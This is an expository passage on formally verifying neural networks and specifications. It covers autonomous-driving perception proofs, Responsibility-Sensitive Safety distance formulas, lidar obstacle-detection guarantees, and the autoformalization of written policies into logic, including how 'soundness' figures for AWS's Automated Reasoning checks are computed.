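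A classifier built this way can detect only what f's earlier layers have preserved, so it misses some of the same things f does. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train one to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, it performed little better than chance. They suspect that the Audi network had discarded this information because choosing a steering point did not require it.

The proof may add little to a direct test of f. Anyone who can measure g's miss rate on labelled images of stop signs can also run f on the same images and count how often it fails to slow down. Since f provably slows down wherever g detects a sign, it cannot fail on more of those images than g does. Testing f directly therefore bounds its failure rate at least as tightly as testing g.

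Using g can still be worthwhile. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators, or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV, might supply specification networks. A body that had tested one g thoroughly could use it to check many manufacturers' networks. The proof also covers images that nobody thought to test, including deliberately manipulated ones, as long as g still detects the sign in them.

### Images from a generator

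A network can also produce the images instead of judging them. Serrano and colleagues describe a scene by two numbers, the distance d from a car to a lane marking and the angle θ between the car and the marking. A generator G turns the two numbers into an image, and a perception network P estimates the distance from that image. The requirement is that

|P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres for every d and θ in a given range.

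The set of images is now exactly defined as everything G produces from that range. This also makes solving easier, because the solver searches over two numbers instead of every pixel.

Serrano and colleagues collected 10,000 images from the AirSim driving simulator, reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white, and trained both networks on them. They divided the range of positions into a grid of 400 cells, each covering about 13 centimetres of distance and just over half a degree of angle, and ran the solver on each cell. It proved the 0.25-metre bound in 218 cells, found a counterexample in 56 and reached no conclusion in 126. The whole run took about 208 hours.

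In a second experiment, the generator also drew gaps in the lane marking. Although Serrano and colleagues relaxed the bound to 0.5 metres, the solver proved it in only 89 of 242 cells.

A proof for one cell covers infinitely many positions of the car, which no finite test could do. But the proof applies to P on a real road only if G's image for each position resembles what a camera would record there. As evidence, Serrano and colleagues report an average structural similarity of 0.823 between the generator's images and the simulator's, where 1 means identical. This average does not limit how bad the worst image in a cell may be, and it does not measure similarity to images of a real road. If G draws the marking slightly too close at some angle, P could pass the check and still misjudge real distances. P and G also learned from the same 10,000 images, so any peculiarity of the simulator would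 affect both.

However, nobody had to judge what these images show, because the simulator supplied d and θ for each one. On a real road, engineers could measure both with instruments. They could therefore test the premise about G by parking a car at measured positions and comparing its photographs with the generated images. They would still be testing a sample and would have to decide how much similarity is enough, but their reference would be a measurement rather than a labeller's opinion. This works because distance is measurable, and it would be harder to do for a category like "pedestrian".

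### A simulator that defines the pedestrian

Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, do try to extend the idea to pedestrians. A driving simulator has settings, which they call s, that list every pedestrian and their positions along with the weather and the road. A function g turns these settings into an image. If p is the perception network, the ideal requirement is

p(g(s)) = s for all settings s,

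which means that the network recovers the full description of the scene from the image. A looser version allows an error of up to ε. "Pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws when somebody adds a pedestrian to the settings. Engineers could verify the part of the software that chooses driving actions separately, since it works from a list of objects. If traffic rules differ between countries, they would not have to repeat the proof about perception.

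Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the simulator's images must be realistic enough and cover sufficiently diverse situations. Both conditions are empirical premises. The guarantee does not cover people on electric scooters, for example, if the simulator's designers never included them.

Hidden objects are also a problem for the formula. Suppose one setting places a pedestrian completely behind a parked van, and another describes the same scene without the pedestrian. The simulator draws the same image for both, so p must give the same output for both. That output can be within ε of both settings only if they differ by at most 2ε, so no network can meet a stricter requirement. Girard-Satabin and colleagues allow engineers to leave out irrelevant settings, but the number of pedestrians matters. Somebody would have to define which pedestrians count as visible. In a simulator, at least, that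 definition can be exact, such as a minimum number of pixels.

In 2019 this was mostly a plan. The only worked example uses small black-and-white images in which each obstacle is a single white pixel, and the network must output "change direction" if there is an obstacle in the bottom half. The authors claim a proof for this example in their abstract, but they write in the experiments section that results will come in a later version. They also had no convenient way to translate a real simulator into logic. As they point out, an obstacle in the example has an exact formal definition, so even a successful proof would not have tested the difficult part of the proposal.

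### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The networks in these early experiments were tiny. Researchers now try to verify much larger ones in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams competed on 25 sets of tasks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organizers scored them on 30 sets containing 3,618 tasks. One set included the largest network, which had 138 million parameters. Another used networks that classify all 43 types of German traffic sign in the dataset, at up to 64 by 64 pixels, with a limit of eight minutes per task.

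Parameter counts can make the results look better than they are, because some of the tasks for the largest network allow changes to only one pixel. Transformers, the architecture behind most recent language models, remain hard to verify. The team that supplied two image transformers for the competition cut down their layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

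Verification tools can also be wrong. The competition's organizers generally do not know the right answer to a task in advance. They award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for an incorrect one, and when tools disagree, the organizers accept a claimed violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample. Many tools also reason about exact real numbers, while computers round, so an image very close to the boundary between two classes could get one class in the proof and another on the actual hardware. Relying on a proof therefore means assuming that the tool is correct and that rounding does not change the result. These assumptions resemble the ones about Lean's kernel and the computer it runs on, and they do not involve the definition of a stop sign.

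The specifications have changed less than the networks. Most image classification tasks still require certified robustness around labelled images. Several other sets of tasks include exactly defined requirements, for example that a network's plan for a power grid must keep voltages within their limits.

Generators like the one Serrano and colleagues built are now an established part of the competition. One set of tasks joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but take only five numbers as input, one for the distance and four that vary the surroundings. Another set joins a generator to a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. In both sets, the proofs still cover only the images the generator can produce.

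The competition's specification language changed in 2026. The old version could not express properties involving several networks, so researchers had to build workarounds into the networks themselves. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one specification. A rule such as "if g detects a stop sign, f decelerates" should therefore fit the standard format, though somebody still has to supply the network g and measure how often it is wrong.

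A general-purpose model might serve as g for many concepts at once. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions and scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They can then write rules such as "if the classifier outputs truck, the image matches wheels more strongly than ears". CLIP is large enough that a solver would have difficulty with it, so they fit a linear map from the classifier's internal values to CLIP's and use that map to verify the rules.

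This method doesn't require anyone to label images for "wheels", because CLIP has already learned the word from captions. The guarantee depends on two assumptions: that CLIP's scores match what people mean by "wheels", and that the linear map preserves those scores. Mangal and colleagues check the first assumption statistically. The map is a best fit to a set of training images, so it can be wrong about images unlike them.

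## Avoiding collisions without recognizing the obstacle

Engineers can also leave the difficult concept out of the specification and state what they want in physical quantities. Consider an emergency braking system that consists of a camera, a neural network that finds objects in the images, a controller that applies the brakes, and the car itself. A requirement on the network alone would need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. A requirement on the whole car can be that

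‖p(t) − q(t)‖ ≥ d for every object and every time t,

where p(t) is the position of the car, q(t) is the position of the object and d is a minimum distance in metres. This is a system-level specification, because it constrains what the complete system does in the world and not what one component outputs.

If the network classifies a pedestrian as a mailbox and the car still stops, the car has met the requirement to avoid a collision. Engineers can also use the distance the car must keep from objects to work out what the network must detect. It has to detect an object in the lane in time for the car to stop, but it is allowed to miss a parked car across the street. This requirement is weaker and more exact than correct classification, though the car still has to locate objects.

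The requirement is too strict, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from hitting it. A usable version has to separate the car's own duties from those of other road users.

### The distance to the car in front

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three work at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident, though it may still be involved in one.

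The simplest rule covers two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane. The gap is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes at a rate of up to b_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r until it stops.

If the rear car starts at speed v_r, it travels at most v_r ρ + ½aρ² during the response time and ends it at speed v_r + aρ. A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car therefore needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r). The front car, starting at speed v_f, moves forward by v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The minimum safe gap is

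d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this number is negative. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rule assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on and the gap only shrinks. It is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the response time is 0.5 seconds. During that time the rear car may accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, so it can cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared and needs 21.5²/8, or 57.8 metres, to stop. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and needs 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

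An inductive argument extends this from one emergency to a whole journey. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. The calculation shows that it cannot hit the front car before then, so each safe stretch of driving is followed by another. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a version of this rule in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that no collision occurs.

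The braking rates, the acceleration and the response time are all assumptions. If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 5 metres less than the formula assumes, and a car following at exactly 43 metres may hit it. Assuming the front car can stop instantly would remove this risk but increase the gap to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think driving this way would prevent a normal flow of traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes the cautious RSS distances to the response time and the weak braking that the formula assumes for the rear car.

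Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the parameter values in RSS. They present RSS as an interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. "Reasonable" has no formal definition either, and choosing a figure such as 8 metres per second squared means deciding what a careful driver may assume. Regulators can stipulate that figure without anyone labelling images, just as one can stipulate that a man is tall at 1.835 metres.

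Researchers continue to adapt the formula. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) uses it to space out air taxis, but cautions that the rule does not guarantee anything about traffic flow. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car, where network delays increase the required gap. In the example above, an extra 0.1 seconds of response time adds almost 4 metres. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a related test with a similar stopping-distance formula, rather than RSS itself, in connection with UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

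### Checking the positions

The formula takes the gap and both speeds as given. If the front car is travelling at 18 metres per second and the rear car's sensors measure 20, the safe gap is nearly 5 metres longer than the rear car calculates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues design their driving policy assuming that the car perceives its surroundings accurately, and they deal with sensing errors separately. A sensing system may miss an object, detect one that isn't there, misjudge its position or speed, or misread its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light.

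They propose to measure these errors by running the sensing system on large sets of recorded driving for which the ground truth is known. They argue that recordings are adequate for testing sensing, because the way a car drives hardly changes what its sensors encounter, but not for testing driving decisions, because other drivers react to those decisions. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would support a target of one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating the same target by driving alone would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and the driving would have to start again after every change to the software.

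Part of the reduction comes from redundancy. They want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one in a thousand of these errors has a cause that affects both subsystems, such as heavy rain, the joint failure rate is more than 30 times the target. Independence is an empirical assumption, and it is much harder to test than either subsystem alone.

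The recordings also need a source of correct answers. If people draw boxes around the cars, the guarantee rests on human labels. For distance and speed, engineers can use instruments instead, as they could for the lane markings. For example, they can fit the second car with a precise positioning receiver. Instruments have errors too, but engineers can calibrate them against a standard metre.

### Obstacles without categories

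RSS still starts from a list of objects. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, ask how little a car must know about an object to avoid hitting it. Staying outside every region that an obstacle occupies is the same as staying outside the union of those regions, so the car doesn't have to tell the obstacles apart. It needs the distance to each obstacle, with a bounded error, and a line on the road that it can't cross without hitting something. Vehicles completely hidden behind a wall don't matter, as long as the car detects the wall.

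This reasoning is sound if the car correctly determines which regions will be occupied over the next few seconds. That is easy when the obstacle is a parked truck. If the obstacle is moving, the car has to predict where it will be, and the obstacle's category may help with the prediction.

Bansal and colleagues chose an existing program, Depth Clustering, which detects obstacles from geometry, without any training. A rotating lidar carries a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it records a column of points, starting with the nearest point on the road. The program calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. The slope is close to zero along a flat road and jumps when a laser hits the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10 degrees in the tests), the program marks that point and every point above it as an obstacle.

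*Perception Simplex* (2022), by the same group, derives exactly when this works. Suppose two neighbouring lasers hit a vertical surface. The line from the last point on the road to the lower point on the surface has some slope α, and the line between the two surface points has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more. That is well above the threshold, so the program always detects the surface. If only one laser hits the surface, the program detects it only when α exceeds 10 degrees.

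At a distance D, the beam from a laser mounted at height H and pointing down at an angle ξ is H − D tan ξ above the road. From the angles of all the lasers, Bansal and colleagues calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the program to be certain to detect it. For the main lidar in Waymo's public dataset, which has 64 lasers, this height is less than half a metre everywhere within 75 metres. This also holds for a surface that leans at 60 degrees and for one that begins 27 centimetres above the road, like the body of a car.

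The derivation depends on several conditions:

| Condition | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Every laser beam that hits a solid surface within range returns a measurable signal | Fog, smoke, dust or rain; extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces |
| The obstacle is wide enough for the beams to hit it, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres | A thin pole far away, or a sheet seen edge-on |
| At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle | Anything closer than about 7 metres, which needs other sensors |
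| The obstacle's surface is steeper than the 10-degree threshold | A low object with gently sloping sides |
| The road keeps the same slope up to the obstacle, or the calculation includes the change | A hill that the calculation leaves out |
| Errors in measured distance stay within a known bound, such as 2 centimetres | A faulty or badly calibrated lidar |

These premises are all empirical, and some are hard to meet. With typical values for how much laser light the air absorbs, a lidar range of 75 metres falls to 7.5 metres in haze and less than one metre in dense fog. But none of the conditions refers to a category of object. An engineer can test them by placing a box of measured height at a measured distance and checking whether the program finds it. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) reuses the detection limit for air taxis under similar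 conditions.

### From a detection limit to a speed limit

A car that is certain to detect obstacles at a distance D can avoid the stationary ones by driving slowly enough to stop within D. If the software takes L seconds to process its data and the brakes slow the car at a rate b, then the speed v must satisfy vL + v²/(2b) ≤ D, which gives

v ≤ √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL.

Perception Simplex uses this limit in a system with two layers. Ordinary driving software with neural networks, Baidu's Apollo, drives the car, and Depth Clustering runs beside it. The system brakes if Depth Clustering finds an obstacle that the networks have missed and the car might hit it before stopping. The theorem guarantees that the car avoids stationary obstacles that the networks miss, provided that the obstacles are taller than a chosen height, the detection conditions hold, and the car stays below the speed limit.

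For a simulated car approaching the back of a parked sedan, 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. This implies that the program was certain to detect the sedan only within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The lidar's 32 lasers were spread over a wide angle, which left large gaps between the beams.

Bansal and colleagues simulated starting speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second and distances from 10 to 100 metres, and deleted the obstacle from the networks' output. Below the limit, the outcomes were the same as with immediate full braking. Some runs must still have ended in a collision, because a car that starts 10 metres away at 15 metres per second cannot stop in time whatever it detects. Above the limit, the car crashed more often than it did with immediate full braking.

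They also ran the detection program on real lidar recordings from 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes in Waymo's dataset. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the lidar. An automatic comparison with the labels found 7,402 of them adequately detected and 163 apparently missed. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and counted none as real misses. In 153 cases they judged that the labelled box was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the program had split one vehicle into two pieces.

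The 7,565 obstacles are not independent, because the same vehicles appear in frame after frame of only 16 scenes. If they were, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.04 percent. The researchers were also judging their own system, and the count would leave out any object that both the labellers and the program overlooked. The test therefore used human labels, even though the program doesn't. The labels seem to have been less accurate than the program here, and measured boxes on a test track would be a better reference.

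A track test would not determine the minimum height of obstacle that a car must detect. Bansal and colleagues leave this to regulation, and give the example of a rule that cars must detect everything at least 10 centimetres high. Whoever sets the minimum has to consider which objects it should include. A person lying on the road may be less than 30 centimetres high, so a guarantee for obstacles of 75 centimetres or more does not cover that person. A minimum low enough to cover them would shorten the distance at which detection is certain and so reduce the permitted speed.

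### Friction, plastic bags and children

Stopping distances depend on the road as well as the sensors. The simulations allowed braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, so a car certain to detect an obstacle 21 metres away could travel at 17.7 metres per second and still stop in time. On a wet road where the tyres can manage only 4 metres per second squared, that speed falls to about 13. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that their parameters can differ for wet, icy or snowy roads, so the car must still determine the road's condition.

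*VLM-CASE* (2026) connects the RSS formula to a reported road condition, in a system that uses a model trained on images and text. It assumes a braking rate of μg, up to the limit of the brakes, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. In the earlier example, the safe gap is about 44 metres if μ is 0.4 and more than 100 metres if μ is 0.2. The formula also adds a margin that grows with speed and poor visibility. If a model estimates μ from images of the road, the guarantee again depends on a tested classifier, this time for ice. But friction is measurable, so engineers can check the estimates with instruments instead of relying on people's judgments of which roads look slippery.

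A program that treats everything solid as an obstacle will also brake for things a driver would ignore, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road. The detection theorem rules out certain misses but doesn't limit false alarms. Depth Clustering has further steps that reduce them, but Bansal and colleagues concede that their analysis does not cover those steps. In one simulated drive past an obstacle in the next lane, the added layer caused some extra braking with little effect on the car's speed. False alarms matter more than that drive suggests, because they give a company a reason to weaken the safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking by a second. To drive through the bag on purpose, the system must classify it as harmless, which lidar does not measure.

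Braking may also be the wrong response. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page describes a car that veers into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, if it can do so without causing another crash. Perception Simplex can only brake, so Bansal and colleagues limit when it intervenes. If a deer jumps into the road and the networks miss it, Perception Simplex brakes. Once the networks detect the deer, it releases the brakes and lets the driving software decide, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse crash with another vehicle. The guarantee does not cover obstacles that the software detects and then handles badly. Bansal and colleagues count the Tempe crash among the failures that motivate their design. But Uber's software had located Elaine Herzberg and mispredicted her path, so this override might not have braked for her.

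Categories are hardest to avoid in prediction. To decide whether a moving obstacle poses a risk, Perception Simplex calculates everywhere it could be, given its speed and maximum acceleration. That maximum depends on the kind of obstacle, and is zero for a lamp post but not for a child. RSS also needs separate parameters for pedestrians, and rules about when they have priority. As an illustration, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that a person standing in a residential street takes half a second to respond and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so a car must be able to stay 50 centimetres away. On a fast road with a sidewalk, they let the car assume that a pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, which may be reasonable for most adults but not for a five-year-old chasing a ball.

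A car would not need to recognize obstacles if it assumed that every object might run into the road. At 10 metres per second, with half a second to respond and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 3 seconds to stop. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 9 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow down for every lamp post and parked car within 9 metres of its path. A more practical design would treat each object as a possible child until a classifier identified it as something that cannot run. The only dangerous classification error would then be mistaking a child for something that cannot run, and engineers would have to use labelled images of children to measure how often that happens.

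## Company policies translated into logic

Distances and speeds can replace some of the words in a car's specification, but a refund policy or a staff handbook is written entirely in ordinary language. Autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary language into a formal language, might make such documents usable in proofs. Since August 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has sold a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. A solver does the comparison by proof, but language models first have to translate both the policy and the answer into logic.

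### From a document to a verdict

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues give more detail in a later version with the same title. Most of these researchers work at AWS.

The first stage happens before the chatbot goes into use. Software splits the policy into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for constraint solvers. One example is a park's pricing policy. The variable isLowSeason is true or false, and its description is "Whether the admission day is in the low season". Under one rule, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee if isLowSeason is true. The description is what Jackson calls a designation.

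The second stage happens whenever the chatbot answers a question. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C, using the policy's variables. A solver checks whether the translations agree, and by default the service goes on only if all three do. If M stands for the policy's rules, the main verdicts are:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
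| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither |
| Impossible | P contradicts M |

Suppose a senior has $35.40 for a low-season visit to the park, and the chatbot says this is not enough. Seniors get 40 percent off the $37.50 fee but pay a $10 processing fee, and a 10 percent tax applies to the "final expense", so the total is $35.75. But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each, and each credit covers a dollar of the fee. Using credits caps the discount at 25 percent, which raises the fee to $38.125 before tax. The senior can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pay the rest in cash, for a total of $35.34 with tax. The chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy, so the verdict is Satisfiable. An and colleagues had two Claude models check the same answer, and both accepted it.

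The result depends on how "final expense" is interpreted in the translation, and the solver cannot determine which interpretation is correct. An and colleagues apply the tax to what the visitor actually spends. If the tax applies to the $38.125 fee instead, the credits bring the total to $35.94, and the chatbot was right unless the visitor can decline the discount to avoid the processing fee.

| Step | Who or what performs it | How people check it |
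|---|---|---|
| Policy to rules and variables | A language model, then optional human editing | Review, tests, an automatic fidelity score |
| Question and answer to P and C | Three language models | Proof that the translations agree; tests of whether they are right |
| Rules and premises to verdict | A solver | Proof |
| Premises to the facts | Nobody | The service does not check it |

The tests in the first row include human labels. AWS's launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), uses a mortgage policy as an example. The service generates scenarios from the rules, and the user marks each one as possible or impossible. The user then adds sample questions and answers, along with the verdict each pair should get.

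### A fake doctor's note

In its user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS warns that a Valid verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. Its example is the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which might pass as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake.

Suppose the school's policy becomes the rule

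hasDoctorsNote → maySubmitLate.

The translation turns the student's sentence into the premise hasDoctorsNote and the conclusion maySubmitLate. The proof is valid, but the translation omits the word "fake" because the policy has no variable for it.

If the school adds a variable noteIsGenuine and requires it in the rule, this student's claim is no longer valid. But a student who says the note is genuine will still pass, because the service takes the premises from the conversation. Checking them would require calling the doctor. A note could also be genuine but belong to a sibling or date from last year. Someone has to anticipate each possibility and add a variable for it.

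### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertises the service with a figure of "up to 99%", which it describes as verification accuracy in the launch post and as accuracy "at detecting correct responses" in a shorter announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Neither names a dataset. In the closest published result, three months later, Bayless and colleagues claimed that the service "exceeds 99% soundness".

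In logic, a sound system proves only what really follows. An and colleagues borrow the word for a rate:

soundness = 1 − (answers wrongly approved as Valid) / (all answers checked).

Their test data come from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with human-annotated answers. They kept 377 correct answers and made 172 incorrect or incomplete ones mechanically, for instance by removing a necessary condition or changing a yes to a no. Another 14 questions have no answer in the documents. The service checked all 563 items three times, using policies that nobody had corrected by hand.

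| | Approved as Valid | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| All other answers | 10 | 548 |

Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give a soundness of 99.4 percent. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is about 42 percent. The service approved only 15 percent of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

A service that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100 percent. One that approved everything would have a soundness of 99 percent if the chatbot it checked were right 99 percent of the time. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. The one-in-18 figure is more relevant to a customer who reads "Valid" on the screen.

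An and colleagues also asked three language models to judge the answers directly and required a unanimous vote. The models wrongly approved 30 answers, compared with 10 for the service, but they also approved more than twice as many correct ones. About 8 percent of the models' approvals were wrong, compared with 6 percent of the service's. Most of the service's advantage in soundness therefore comes from approving fewer answers. An and colleagues concede that the mechanical changes may not resemble the errors chatbots make.

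Low approval rates matter less if the company can improve the answers that weren't approved. The service explains each verdict, and a language model can use the explanation to revise its answer. On the policies of six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers judged Valid from 9 to 46 percent, although the service itself judged the answers.

In a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, several person-hours of human editing improved the rules' results on 62 test items. Wrong approvals fell from two to zero, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25 to 45.5 percent. Only 18 of the items should not have been approved, so the true rate of wrong approvals on such answers could still be around 15 percent. The editors had also seen some of the tests.

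The solver exposed some of the faults that were repaired. One part of the policy denies a refund to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but a later part allows one if the airline denied them boarding. The translation did not encode the second rule as an exception to the first, so the solver reported a contradiction. Another clause offers a refund when departure is at least five hours late but does not state whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it. Both readings are consistent with the rest of the policy, so only the airline can decide which one applies.

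### How often translations miss the meaning

Programming provides better evidence about translation errors because researchers have large collections of English requirements paired with formal specifications. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, each with a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it with three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent wrote its own specification from the English description and tried to prove it equivalent to the reference. If the proof failed, the agent could report that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were defensible readings of the English.

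Sosso and colleagues merged the reports from up to three runs with Claude and counted a reference as flawed if any run found a bug in it, which gave 80 flawed references out of 161. They inspected Claude's arguments themselves, then sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted all of them. The count therefore has the agreement of people who had some reason to dispute it. However, the CLEVER team was reviewing arguments for errors already identified, not judging the specifications blind.

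In 48 of the 80 cases, the author expressed the idea incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the meaning required "if … then". Suppose every item in a list must be positive. The specification should require, for every number i, that if i is a position in the list, the item there is positive. With "and", it also requires every number to be a position in the list, which no program can satisfy. In 21 other cases, the author misread the English. A further 13 problems, not among the 80, have a sound reference but allow another reasonable reading.

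Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the flawed references. In 34 cases, Claude wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification.

CLEVER may have an unusually high share of faulty specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites another benchmark whose developers read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated, which is still roughly a quarter in total. Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for company policies.

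Amster and colleagues also tested whether models can catch such errors. Their dataset has 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, in Lean and three other languages for machine-checked proof, Dafny, Isabelle and Rocq. The labels have different origins:

| Pairs | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 825 originals | faithful | The benchmarks they come from |
| 1,029 rewrites that preserve meaning | faithful | Proof that the rewrite is equivalent to the original |
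| 1,380 damaged pairs | unfaithful | The change made, such as negating the statement |

The rewrites stop a model from scoring well just by noticing that someone has edited a statement. But proving that a rewrite is equivalent to the original does not show that the original was right, so all 1,854 "faithful" labels depend on the people who built the source benchmarks. The CLEVER audit is a reason not to assume that those labels are accurate.

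The tool, claimcheck, uses back-translation. One model describes the formal statement in plain English without access to the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array. The formal statement keeps everything from position 0 to the second-last position, which the first model describes as all elements except the last one. The formal statement looks plausible, but the mistake is easy to spot in English.

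Amster and colleagues average the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of unfaithful pairs caught, so always giving the same answer scores 50. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 to 84, depending on the language, when it compared the requirement and the formal statement directly. With claimcheck it scored 88 to 93. When the first model could read the requirement, the share of errors caught fell by 6 to 9 points, probably because the model's description drifted towards the requirement. A stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, already scored 91 to 95 by direct comparison and gained much less from a variant of the tool.

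These scores probably overstate the models' ability. In Isabelle and Rocq, most of the unfaithful statements are simple negations, which are the easiest errors in the dataset to catch. Every example is also short, whereas a refund policy runs to several pages and its exceptions may be far from the rules they modify.

Models now do this kind of checking in practical systems too. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translate written rules for AI agents into Cedar, a language for access policies. A program checks the result for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a language model judges whether it matches the original text. On ordinary tasks with medical records, the translated rules blocked 94 to 100 percent of runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as broader coverage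 than earlier handwritten rules. It could also mean that the translation is too strict, and they did not measure whether the agents could still do useful work.

### Only the user can say

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appears twice. Both specifications are precise, but the request doesn't show which one the user meant.

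Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user wants into checkable specifications, from a few tests to a complete formal description. He distinguishes it from autoformalization, which starts from a complete text. Company policies fall somewhere between the two, because they are longer than a programmer's request but, as the five-hour clause shows, still have gaps.

His claim is about authority and does not imply that users are good at checking. In one case he describes, expert reviewers gave a "strong" rating to a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, without repeats. The experts missed that an empty result always satisfies this. Automated tests found the gap by replacing correct outputs with altered ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

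People do better with concrete questions. A system called TiCoder generates several programs from a request, finds inputs on which they behave differently, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-generated code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. Each answer is a human label on an input selected because its label helps the system choose between the programs.

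Comparing independent formalizations takes less of the user's time. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett formalize a passage of law, translate it back into English, formalize the translation, and use a solver to check whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tried this on Texas's transport code and its parks and wildlife code.

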